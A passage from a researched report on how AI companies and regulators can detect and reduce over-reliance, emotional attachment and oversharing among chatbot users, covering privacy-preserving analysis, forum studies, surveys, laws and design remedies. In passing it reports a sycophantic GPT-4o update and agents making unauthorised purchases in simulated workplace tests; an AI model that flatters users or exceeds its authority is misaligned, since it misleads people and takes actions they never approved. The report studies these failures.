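Each of these methods requires the company to keep or examine more of what people say. Even a flag can expose a user, because someone may have to read the chat to confirm it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. One reviewer said she used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living. If only 12% of flags are correct, most of the flagged chats a reviewer reads would come from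 people who did not show the pattern.

Anthropic designed Clio, the tool behind the study of 1.5 million conversations, to avoid this. The first model leaves personal details out of its descriptions, the software drops small clusters (such as those with fewer than 50 chats), and a final model grades each summary for privacy. In August 2026 the company, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, announced a pilot that let outside researchers run studies with it. An outside audit failed to identify any user.

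These protections reduce the risk without removing it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a local copy of Clio, rather than the live system, on invented medical chats and found that an attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of them. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring further protections, but they argue that only a formal mathematical guarantee of privacy would be enough.

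Following users over time poses a greater privacy risk than studying single chats, because the company has to keep an identifier that links each person's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed details such as email addresses, replaced names with anonymous identifiers and reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. These steps protect users from the paper's readers, but they give less protection against anyone who obtains the linked logs, since a year of someone's chats reveals far more than a single chat. Zaman and Garimella could infer many users' countries even after removing what the users had said about themselves.

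A company could delete the conversations and keep only a weekly score for each user, such as the share of drafts they edited. The scores take up little space and would show that Nadia edited a smaller share of her drafts in March than in January. But a list of users who are probably lonely or dependent is itself sensitive, and valuable to anyone who wants to sell them something. Character.AI's risk scores for flagged users were among the records that worried the Illinois attorney general when the company was up for sale.

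A company that uses a comparison group must record which version each person received, which is harmless by itself. A bigger concern is that it must track outcomes for everyone in both groups, including people who never used the feature. The company is also experimenting on users who may not know about the experiment, and agreeing to general terms of service is weak consent to a test of whether a product makes people lonelier.

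At the other extreme, *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes watching only aggregate signals, such as sudden changes in the volume of output or the same text structures turning up in unrelated tasks. People would interpret the signals, and nobody would track individuals between sessions. The proposal includes no measurements. This approach could give early warning that something had changed after an update, but it couldn't show whether a rise in late-night chats came from new users or from the same people staying up later.

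A company could also follow only users who volunteer, tell them exactly what it will link, and let them leave and withdraw their data. *The New Shape of Search* tracked people who had agreed to this kind of linking, and still published only aggregate results because linked browsing and chats are more sensitive than either alone. But volunteers may differ from other users, since people ashamed of how much they depend on a chatbot are unlikely to sign up.

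## What do surveys, public posts and legal reports add?

A company's logs record only what happens in the chat. If Nadia stopped using the chatbot in July, the logs would show no more activity, and the company couldn't tell whether she had recovered, switched to a rival or lost her job over the disputed notice. People outside the company know even less, because they depend on what it chooses to publish.

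Researchers can use a survey to ask Nadia whether she still rings her sister. People who have quit using an AI product can explain why in public posts, and a law can require a company to disclose information it would prefer to keep private.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened one day after ChatGPT's launch. The posts date from December 2022 to November 2025. The study excluded deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

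The researchers did not start with a list of topics. They let software find them:

1. An OpenAI model turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a program that finds recurring patterns in such numbers, learned 128 "features" and linked each post to at most four of them. Posts with more votes and comments counted for more.
3. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, read examples and gave each feature a name, such as "using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy".
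4. The researchers dropped 42 features that were too general, too rare, or about images or product releases. GPT-4.1 mini then labelled every post for the other 86.

For each feature, the team calculated the daily share of posts, smoothed it over 30 days, and fitted a line that could change slope only on the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases:

expected share = starting share + sum over past releases of (change in slope × days since release)

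A change counted as stable if it appeared in at least half of 100 repeat analyses, each using a random resample of the posts. Posts about therapy and posts about companionship both had a stable upward change on 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out.

| Subject of the post | January 2023 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (peak, April 2025) |
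| Giving ChatGPT a name | 0.5% | 1.4% (peak, April 2025) |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) |

The method can't date the change as precisely as this suggests. The nearest other dates on the list were in January and July 2024, so the line would probably have changed slope at GPT-4o's release even if the rise had begun a few weeks earlier. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024, which could have encouraged attachment. Dai and colleagues do not claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the rise.

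Therapy and companionship were largely separate topics. Only 364 posts concerned both, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship. People who wrote only about companionship complained of a recent drop in quality in 6.6% of posts, compared with 1.0% for those who wrote only about therapy. This is consistent with the distress that updates cause attached users. The companionship group raised privacy concerns in 0.4% of posts, compared with 3.5% for therapy and 1.6% for the forum as a whole. Attached users may worry less about privacy, or they may have chosen to write about other things.

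### Would an alarm have sounded in October 2024?

Dai and colleagues also designed a monitoring method, PuLSE, to detect such changes as they happen. It processes posts in date order and runs two kinds of test. The first checks whether the current set of features still describes new posts well. If it doesn't, the software learns a new set, which it did three times in the three years. The second checks whether the share of posts showing selected features has risen more than 5% above its earlier level.

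The second test works like a gambler betting that the share has risen. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each day:

new stake = old stake × (1 + bet × (today's share − 1.05 × earlier share))

The bet is a number between 0 and 1 that the software adjusts over time. The software sends an alert when the stake passes 10. If the share has not actually risen, the chance of a false alert is at most 10%, however long the test runs. If the share stays five percentage points above the threshold and the software always bets the maximum, the stake grows by 5% a day and passes 10 on day 48. To watch three features with the same overall risk of a false alert, the software has to wait until a stake passes 30, which takes 70 days at the same growth rate.

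On the real posts, the team started a test in April 2024 on a feature named "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant". PuLSE would have raised an alert on 20 October 2024 if it monitored only that feature, on 29 October if it monitored three features, and on 17 December if it monitored all 64 then in use. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

These dates benefit from hindsight, because Dai and colleagues already knew that therapy posts had risen when they picked the feature by hand. This is less of a problem for the December date, since someone watching all 64 features would not have needed to guess which one mattered. But that person might also have received alerts about many harmless trends, and the researchers report dates only for features they selected.

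The result also depends on which set of features the software had learned. With the first set, from March 2023, the therapy feature never set off an alert. With the second, from September 2023, the closest match was "medical and psychological advice". It would have set off an alert on 19 December 2024 if it were the only feature monitored, but not until 30 May 2025, after the withdrawal, if it were one of 64. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have set off an alert in October 2024, but a safety team would probably not have treated users' thanks as a warning sign.

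Even a timely alert would have shown only that people were posting more about therapy, and a fifth of the posts about therapy alone also described ChatGPT's positive impact. The idea of emotional reliance would not have been new to OpenAI either. The paper's abstract puts the alert months before any public acknowledgement by the company, but its appendix notes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, had a section on emotional reliance. OpenAI could also have measured the growth more directly in its own logs. The alert would have been more useful to outsiders, who couldn't see the logs and could have used it to ask the company for figures.

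### Who posts, and about what

Reddit's users are younger, more often male and white, and better educated than the public, and most ChatGPT users never post there. But the typical poster posted once in three years, and about half of each day's posts came from first-time posters, so a few obsessive posters do not explain the trends.

A more serious problem is that people post about what seems new or upsetting. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% to 1.6% of the total, and posts about education from 5.1% to 1.2%. Users are very unlikely to have stopped using ChatGPT for code and homework. Dai and colleagues think these uses had become too ordinary to mention. A forum is therefore a fairly good place to look for attachment and anger, but a poor one to look for over-reliance. Nadia, for example, had nothing new or upsetting to post about in March, when she was skimming her letters.

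The share of therapy posts rose from 0.7% to 3.0%, and a decline in posts on other subjects can't explain much of that growth. If the number of therapy posts hadn't increased, the number of other posts would have had to fall by 77% to produce that rise.

In September 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. This is a share of messages, not posts, so it doesn't contradict the forum data. But Dai and colleagues compare it with forum posts from the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. That week, 1,332 posts (27% of the total) complained about the new version, loss of control over models or missing conversations. At least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional use.

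Dai and colleagues take the gap between 1.9% and 30.5% as some evidence of how much this use matters to people. That is reasonable, since a use that makes up few messages can still account for much of the distress when a product changes. But the gap doesn't show how many people were distressed. Someone who has lost a companion is more likely to post about it than someone who now gets slightly worse spreadsheet formulas, and 406 posts are very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

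### When questionnaires and users disagree

A survey can reach people who never post, but its results depend on how it defines dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The researchers recruited participants through a newsletter for Microsoft interns and an online research panel. Seventy-four participants agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots.

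The participants also answered items from existing questionnaires about problematic use, emotional dependence and addiction. People who called themselves dependent scored higher on some items than the others. But on every dependence questionnaire, both groups' overall scores were on the "disagree" side of the scale.

| Statement | Scale | Typical answer, felt dependent | Typical answer, others |
|---|---|---|---|
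| Relies too much on AI chatbots | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Feels uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Becomes fully absorbed when using them | 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Is emotionally dependent on them | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1 |

A company that counted only people on the "agree" side would therefore have missed many of the 74. The oddest result is in the first row, where the typical person who felt dependent did not agree that they relied on chatbots too much.

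The written answers help explain this. Many of the questionnaire items come from addiction research and ask about distress, craving and loss of control. The participants instead mostly described asking a chatbot first about almost everything, using it to save effort, and handing over their learning, decisions and feelings. One programmer who had gone from writing code to reviewing the AI's had noticed their skills "begin to atrophy". Another participant said that using AI for schoolwork had improved their grades but reduced how much they learned.

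Milton and colleagues conclude that questionnaires should start from users' own experience of dependence. The disagreement may also arise because the questions concern different kinds of dependence. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship, so their low scores for emotional dependence may be correct, and those who called themselves "dependent" may have meant that they over-relied on chatbots for study and work. The survey also encouraged a broad reading of the word because it used the example of people who are "dependent" on glasses to see, and anyone who agreed in that sense was not reporting a problem.

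Both measures also rely on people judging themselves. Only a test without AI, like those in the trials with students and programmers, could show whether the programmer had lost skill. But the study makes low scores on such questionnaires less reassuring. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, average dependence stayed near the bottom of the scale for more than a year. The participants may have been fine, or the scale may have measured the wrong things.

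People in the study who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length barely differed between the two groups. Feeling dependent had a correlation of 0.53 with frequency of use and 0.17 with session length, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Milton and colleagues do not think this is enough to justify changing the law. Still, it raises doubts about the three-hour warnings in some American laws, since someone who asks a chatbot forty short questions a day would never see one.

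### What practitioners say they cannot monitor

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the whole field, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The document's number is NIST AI 800-4. Its authors held three workshops in April and May 2025, with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks into six kinds of monitoring, and the team did the same with extracts from the papers:

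- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operations: is the service consistent across all the computers it runs on?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and is the system transparent and its output good?
- Security: is the system open to attack or misuse?
- Compliance: does the system meet laws, standards and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: does the system help people to flourish?

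Most of this report's subject falls under human factors, where Rao and colleagues list five gaps:

- There is too little research on how users and AI systems change each other.
- Records of use don't show what users intend or how they see the system.
- Monitors don't understand well how people's behaviour changes as they use a system. Participants asked how to watch for sycophancy and for designs that make a chatbot seem human.
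- Companies know little about who is using a system, such as children or doctors, and it is hard to find out without identifying people.
- Companies could learn more from the usage data they already collect.

Surveys, public posts and legal reports add one barrier, the effort of collecting feedback. A participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The difference is only weak evidence of neglect, because workshop remarks depend on who came and what the organisers asked.

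NIST AI 800-4 is not a standard, so a company can't pass or fail it. NIST's *New Report* notes that it leaves basic questions open, including how often to monitor and how to reduce the burden on users. Workshop participants also pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Even willing companies would find some harms hard to report. If a product makes thousands of people slightly worse at their jobs, there may be no single incident to report.

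### What the law requires companies to watch for

California was the first state to pass a law on companion chatbots with safety rules for children, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include general assistants as well as companion apps. It excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not apply to a chatbot like Air Canada's.

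Operators must have a procedure to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the procedure. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

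From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their procedures and stating how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The office will post data from the reports online. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companies each have 5,000 users who express suicidal thoughts. One detects 90% of them and makes 4,500 referrals, while the other detects 30% and makes 1,500. The second company's product would look safer if judged by that number alone. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, which may help, but the report need not include the number of users, the cases missed or what happened after a referral.

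California went further in September 2026, when the governor signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If Milton and colleagues' finding also holds for younger users, a limit on session length would miss many who feel dependent.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and to remind users, adults as well as children, every three hours that the companion is not human. As passed, it did not require companies to file regular reports.

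China's internet regulator proposed much broader duties in draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, and step in when they find extreme emotion or addiction. A person would have to take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide. Providers would also need users' separate consent to train models on their conversations, and large services would have to submit safety assessments.

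The duty to assess dependence addresses emotional over-reliance more directly than any American rule. It would also require companies to build classifiers that produce many false alarms when the pattern they look for is rare, and to keep sensitive records about users' feelings in a country where the state has wide access to company data.

Of the four, only the European Union's AI Act mentions over-reliance. It requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams, to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. Companies must also collect data on how these systems perform after release and report serious incidents. They do not have to measure how many wrong outputs people accept, so a company might meet the rule on automation bias with instructions and training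 that do little to reduce that number.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An ordinary chatbot that drafts letters is not a high-risk system. The Act also requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a user's gradual loss of skills or friends would rarely count as one.

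| Law | Status | What companies must watch for or report | Patterns it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force, with annual reports from July 2027 | Suicidal thoughts; number of crisis referrals | Weak recovery, in a crisis only; emotional over-reliance indirectly, through reminders for minors |
| New York, AI companions | In force since November 2025 | Suicidal thoughts | Weak recovery, in a crisis only; emotional over-reliance indirectly, through reminders for everyone |
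| China, draft rules | Draft of December 2025 | Extreme emotion, dependence and suicidal thoughts; safety assessments | Emotional over-reliance; weak recovery, in a crisis; oversharing in part |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Performance after release; serious incidents | Over-reliance, and weak recovery after serious incidents |

Oversharing gets little attention in these laws because general privacy law covers much of what companies may do with personal data. But a company can follow privacy law without checking whether its users understood who could read their chats.

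None of the four requires companies to monitor misplaced authority. The closest they come is the notice that a chatbot is not human, which would not have helped Nadia because she never thought it was human. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues also suggest that such notices do little to reduce a reply's influence. A rule aimed at misplaced authority would have to cover something else, such as how often a product gives legal or medical advice without first asking for the facts it needs. Companies could measure that in their own logs.

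## Which design changes reduce these failures?

A company can change how people read answers, how the model is trained, or how the product manages the conversation, for example by suggesting a break. Experiments on how people read answers have measured what users do, but most published results on training measure only what the model writes.

### Asking for the user's own answer first

If Nadia had written down the notice period she expected before asking the chatbot, a different answer from the chatbot would have given her a reason to look up the rule. Designers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt hasty judgements.

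*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. The study predates the widespread use of chatbots. Its 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit was greatest for people who enjoy thinking hard.

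Most experiments on AI advice already ask participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, as part of the research method. The over-reliance rates they measure may therefore be lower than the rates in products that show the AI's answer immediately.

Prompts that force people to think don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three such prompts failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Asking users to answer first also helps only if they know enough to form an answer. Nadia had thrown out her checklist by June, so she might have guessed.

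Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried a lighter intervention with a language model. They had 704 people practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Apart from a control group, everyone had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave the full answer only on request. The researchers tested two additions, separately and together:

- Feedback between problems told people how much help they had requested so far and what that meant for their skills, and prompted them to reflect.
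- A reward gave 10 points for a correct answer reached with no AI or only general guidance, 5 if the person had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by 53% and raised the odds of success on the test by 51%. For example, if people would otherwise have requested the answer 50% of the time, they would request it 32% of the time with the feedback. If they would otherwise have solved 60% of the test problems, they would solve 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

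Feedback leaves all the help available, so it avoids some of the problems of products that withhold answers. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent, and that some users get around the restriction. But one experiment with fractions can't show whether people would still read such feedback after six months.

### Why explanations can make wrong answers more convincing

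*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether explanations help users spot errors. In the study, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

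| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance rate | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Under-reliance rate | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |
| Minutes spent when the answer was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Over-reliance rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants answered correctly.

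Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. A language model can usually produce reasons for either. To prepare the wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why each of the 12 was correct, and it did so every time. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask one if the answer came with no explanation or sources, compared with 28% if it came with an explanation.

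Some explanations did help, because they revealed the error. In one, Theta answered yes to the question about Brazil, then said that 213 million of the continent's 430 million people live there, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

Whether explanations reduce over-reliance seems to depend on how much effort checking takes. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations helped only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this as weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. Nadia would need longer to check three paragraphs of legal reasoning than to look up the rule herself, so she would probably trust the reasoning or skip it. One sentence quoted from the official guidance,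 with a link, would be much easier to check.

Sources reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Part of that gap may be because careful people click more. Participants also spent about twice as long on questions where they opened a source.

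Adding sources to answers that included an explanation lowered over-reliance by about six percentage points, to roughly the rate for answers with neither. If a chatbot explains everything by default, adding sources may therefore do little more than offset the persuasive effect of its explanations.

### Showing uncertainty

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted answers less when the answers began with "I am not sure". *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites similar evidence that users rely less on a model that expresses doubt in the first person. Lower trust is useful only if the model expresses doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong.

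Suppose Nadia gets 1,000 outputs a month, 50 of them wrong, and the product marks 100 as doubtful. If the marked outputs include 40 of the errors, she can check only those, at two minutes each, and catch up to 40 errors in 200 minutes. If the product marked outputs at random, she would catch about five in the same time. She might then trust the other 45 wrong outputs more than before, because they carried no warning.

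A disclaimer on every answer doesn't help users decide which answers to check. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer alongside highlighting of uncertain words, and acknowledges that a fixed disclaimer may stop working over long use.

People can also learn how reliable a model is if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance to match the model's accuracy within a few rounds. Ordinary users rarely get feedback that quickly, but a product could provide some by picking ten of a user's accepted drafts each month and asking the user to check them against the source file.

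Much of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer, while Nadia mostly uses her chatbot to write. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that writers need to work without interruption, and tests a remedy that doesn't interrupt them. As its title reports, people relied on the AI less. That isn't always an improvement, since most of Nadia's drafts were fine.

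Training users is another option. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop on AI had less than half the odds of accepting a suggested prompt and judged the AI's answers more accurately. Outside a classroom, people have to remember what they learned, and Behavioural Insights Ltd doubts in *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) that many will interrupt a conversation designed to please them.

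### Asking before an agent acts

An agent can ask for the user's approval before it buys something or sends a message. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with deliberately ambiguous instructions, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model.)

| Unauthorised transactions | Without a confirmation policy | With one |
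|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy improved the older model a lot and the newer model, which had less room to improve, only a little. Some of the benefit depends on users reading what they approve, but most of the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment let a dangerous command through.

### Training a model not to encourage exclusive attachment

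OpenAI's October 2025 update is the best-documented attempt to train a model against emotional over-reliance. OpenAI first wrote a guide that distinguished healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment, then trained the model further and tested it again. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project on sensitive conversations, for example by writing ideal replies or rating ChatGPT's. One sample reply, to a user who prefers talking to AI, includes thanks, a statement that the model is meant to add to what people give rather than replace it, and a question about what makes these conversations easier.

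OpenAI estimated that the update reduced poor replies in real use by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. For emotional reliance, it also published two other measurements:

| How OpenAI measured replies | Earlier model | Fall in poor replies |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5, August version | About 95% |
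| Estimate from recent real use | GPT-5, August version | About 80% |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations (n = 507) | GPT-4o | 42% |

The first figure comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the earlier score was bound to be low. OpenAI also trained the new model with the same kind of guidelines that the automated grader applied. Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, 42%, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

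The clinicians also often disagreed with each other about whether a reply was desirable. Their verdicts matched 71% to 77% of the time across all three subjects, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. The automated score of 97% therefore measures how well the model followed OpenAI's guidelines, and clinicians might approve of a much smaller share of its replies.

The October version's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 46% to 44%, and its rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI doesn't link the decline to the emotional training, but a company that tracked only the emotional scores would have missed it.

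### Scores in newer models

OpenAI has since added a harder test, in which a simulated user responds to whatever the model writes over a long conversation. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains, this can reveal problems that appear only after many messages. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives these results for emotional reliance, along with a separate test for users under 18:

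| Model | Long simulated conversations | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 96.5% | 92.7% |

OpenAI considers GPT-5.6 Sol's emotional reliance scores comparable to its predecessor's. It reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both tests.

A model that scores well per message can still fail during a long conversation. If it follows the policy in 96.1% of its messages and its failures are independent, it has about a 45% chance of completing 20 messages without a failure. At 98.9%, the chance is 80%. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the share of conversations without a failure would be higher. The test conversations are also deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures.

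Test scores may not predict what happens in live use. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% on a self-harm test, down from its predecessor's 96.7%, but OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users.

All these scores measure only the model's replies. A model could get a perfect score even if a user talked to it every evening for a year and never spoke to anyone else. To find out whether the training helped users, OpenAI would have to follow them over time and ask whether they felt more in control of their use of the model or saw more of other people.

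Behavioural Insights proposes changing what developers reward. Raters would give high scores to replies with "helpful friction", such as a question that makes the user re-examine an assumption, even if the user would have preferred agreement. A model might also point out that a user's investment ideas had become riskier over several weeks and ask whether she intended that. This addresses the weakness behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. It would also require raters to judge what is good in the long run for someone they don't know.

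### Breaks, limits and other people

Companies can also leave the model's replies alone and change what surrounds them. OpenAI has introduced or announced several such measures:

| Measure | What it does | Results in OpenAI's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | Suggest a pause during a long session | None |
| Parental controls | Let parents manage a teenager's use and receive safety notifications | "Encouraging engagement from families", without figures |
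| Trusted contact | Notifies someone an adult user has chosen when she may need support | None |
| Referral | Directs users in distress to crisis lines or professional care | Scores for the model's replies |
| Safety summaries | Carry short notes about serious risk from one chat to the next | Scores for replies and for the notes |

None of these announcements reports whether users slept better, saw more of their friends or came to less harm.

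Break reminders are simple to add, but users can easily ignore them, and the reminders don't reach people who use a chatbot in many short sessions. A time limit is harder to ignore, but users can avoid it by switching to another product, and it may end a conversation just when someone needs help.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced the trusted contact feature in February. The feature has an advantage over alerting the police or a stranger because the user chooses in advance who will be told. Nadia might choose her sister, who knows her well. But the chosen contact may later become unsuitable. If Nadia had named her husband before they separated and forgotten to change it, an alert in April could have told him about her worst evening.

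Safety summaries come closest to dealing with problems that develop over time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes them as factual notes that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious safety concerns. In difficult tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes about the user. They don't cover emotional attachment, and adding it would mean keeping notes on many more people about something much less clear than a threat of suicide.

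### What critics say, and how far they are right

Extra steps annoy people, who may leave or click through without reading. Participants in the 2021 experiment disliked the most effective designs, and Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands less often after they had seen 50 prompts. It is best to interrupt rarely. If a prompt takes ten seconds, adding one to each of Nadia's 1,000 monthly outputs would take her nearly three hours. Prompting her only on the 50 that involve notices or money would take about eight minutes, and she would be more likely to read the prompts. The product would sometimes misjudge which outputs matter, so this would reduce errors but not eliminate them.

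A more serious objection is that a company shouldn't judge an adult's friendships. A widower who talks to a chatbot every night may be grieving in the way that suits him. Many users will also be flagged by mistake, and telling them to see more friends would insult some of them.

But the measures differ in how much they interfere. A question or a piece of information leaves the widower free to carry on. A limit he sets himself helps him keep to his own decision, while a limit the company imposes overrides it. Companies already influence how much people use their products by sending notifications and, on some companion apps, by making users feel guilty when they say goodbye. They can stop doing this without telling anyone how to live. The objection remains strong against compulsory limits for adults who are not in danger, but it is weaker for children.

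Replies can be safer without being more preachy, at least in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance and was also less likely to add excessive or judgemental caveats. Safety summaries did not meaningfully change which replies users preferred in everyday chats.

Critics also worry that a colder model will fail people whom a warm one was helping. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes the October update as a shift from OpenAI's earlier push for a more empathetic, human-like ChatGPT. Many users mourned GPT-4o's warmth. A model can be warm without encouraging an exclusive bond, as OpenAI's sample reply shows. But the line in that reply saying users "deserve connection with others too" may hurt someone who is housebound or whose partner keeps them from seeing friends. Clinicians who rate the reply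 can't see the user's circumstances. A company could ask isolated users how such replies affected them, before and after an update.

A company that earns more when people use its product more has a reason to avoid remedies that work. For a general assistant, the cost of helping the most attached users may be small. Suppose 0.15% of users are heavily attached and each sends five times as many messages as an average user. They account for about 0.75% of all messages, so halving their use would cut the total by less than 0.4%. A companion app may depend much more on such users and so have more to lose. Competition makes this worse, because a company that acts alone may lose customers to competitors that do nothing. Legal duties that apply to every company reduce that disadvantage. Lawsuits also make inaction expensive, and by February 2026 a California court had combined mental health cases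 involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

### A plan for one product team

Suppose the team behind a general assistant with a million weekly users wants to reduce emotional over-reliance. It looks for three signs in each user's week:

- She has more sessions after midnight than in her first month.
- She seeks emotional support on at least four days.
- She writes that the chatbot has replaced other people, or that she has tried to cut down and failed.

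The threshold flags users who show at least two signs in three weeks out of four. Suppose 1,500 users have the problem, and the threshold flags 900 of them along with about 1,000 others. Only about 47% of the flags would then be correct, so the first response must not harm users who don't have the problem.

| When | What the product does |
|---|---|
| The user reaches the threshold | Stops sending her evening notifications and invitations to continue |
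| The pattern lasts two more weeks | Asks once whether she is happy with how often they talk, with an option never to be asked again |
| She would like to cut down | Offers a daily limit that she sets and can remove, and the chance to name a trusted contact |
| She replies that she can't stop or has nobody else | Helps her find a counsellor, support group or helpline, and offers to draft the first message |

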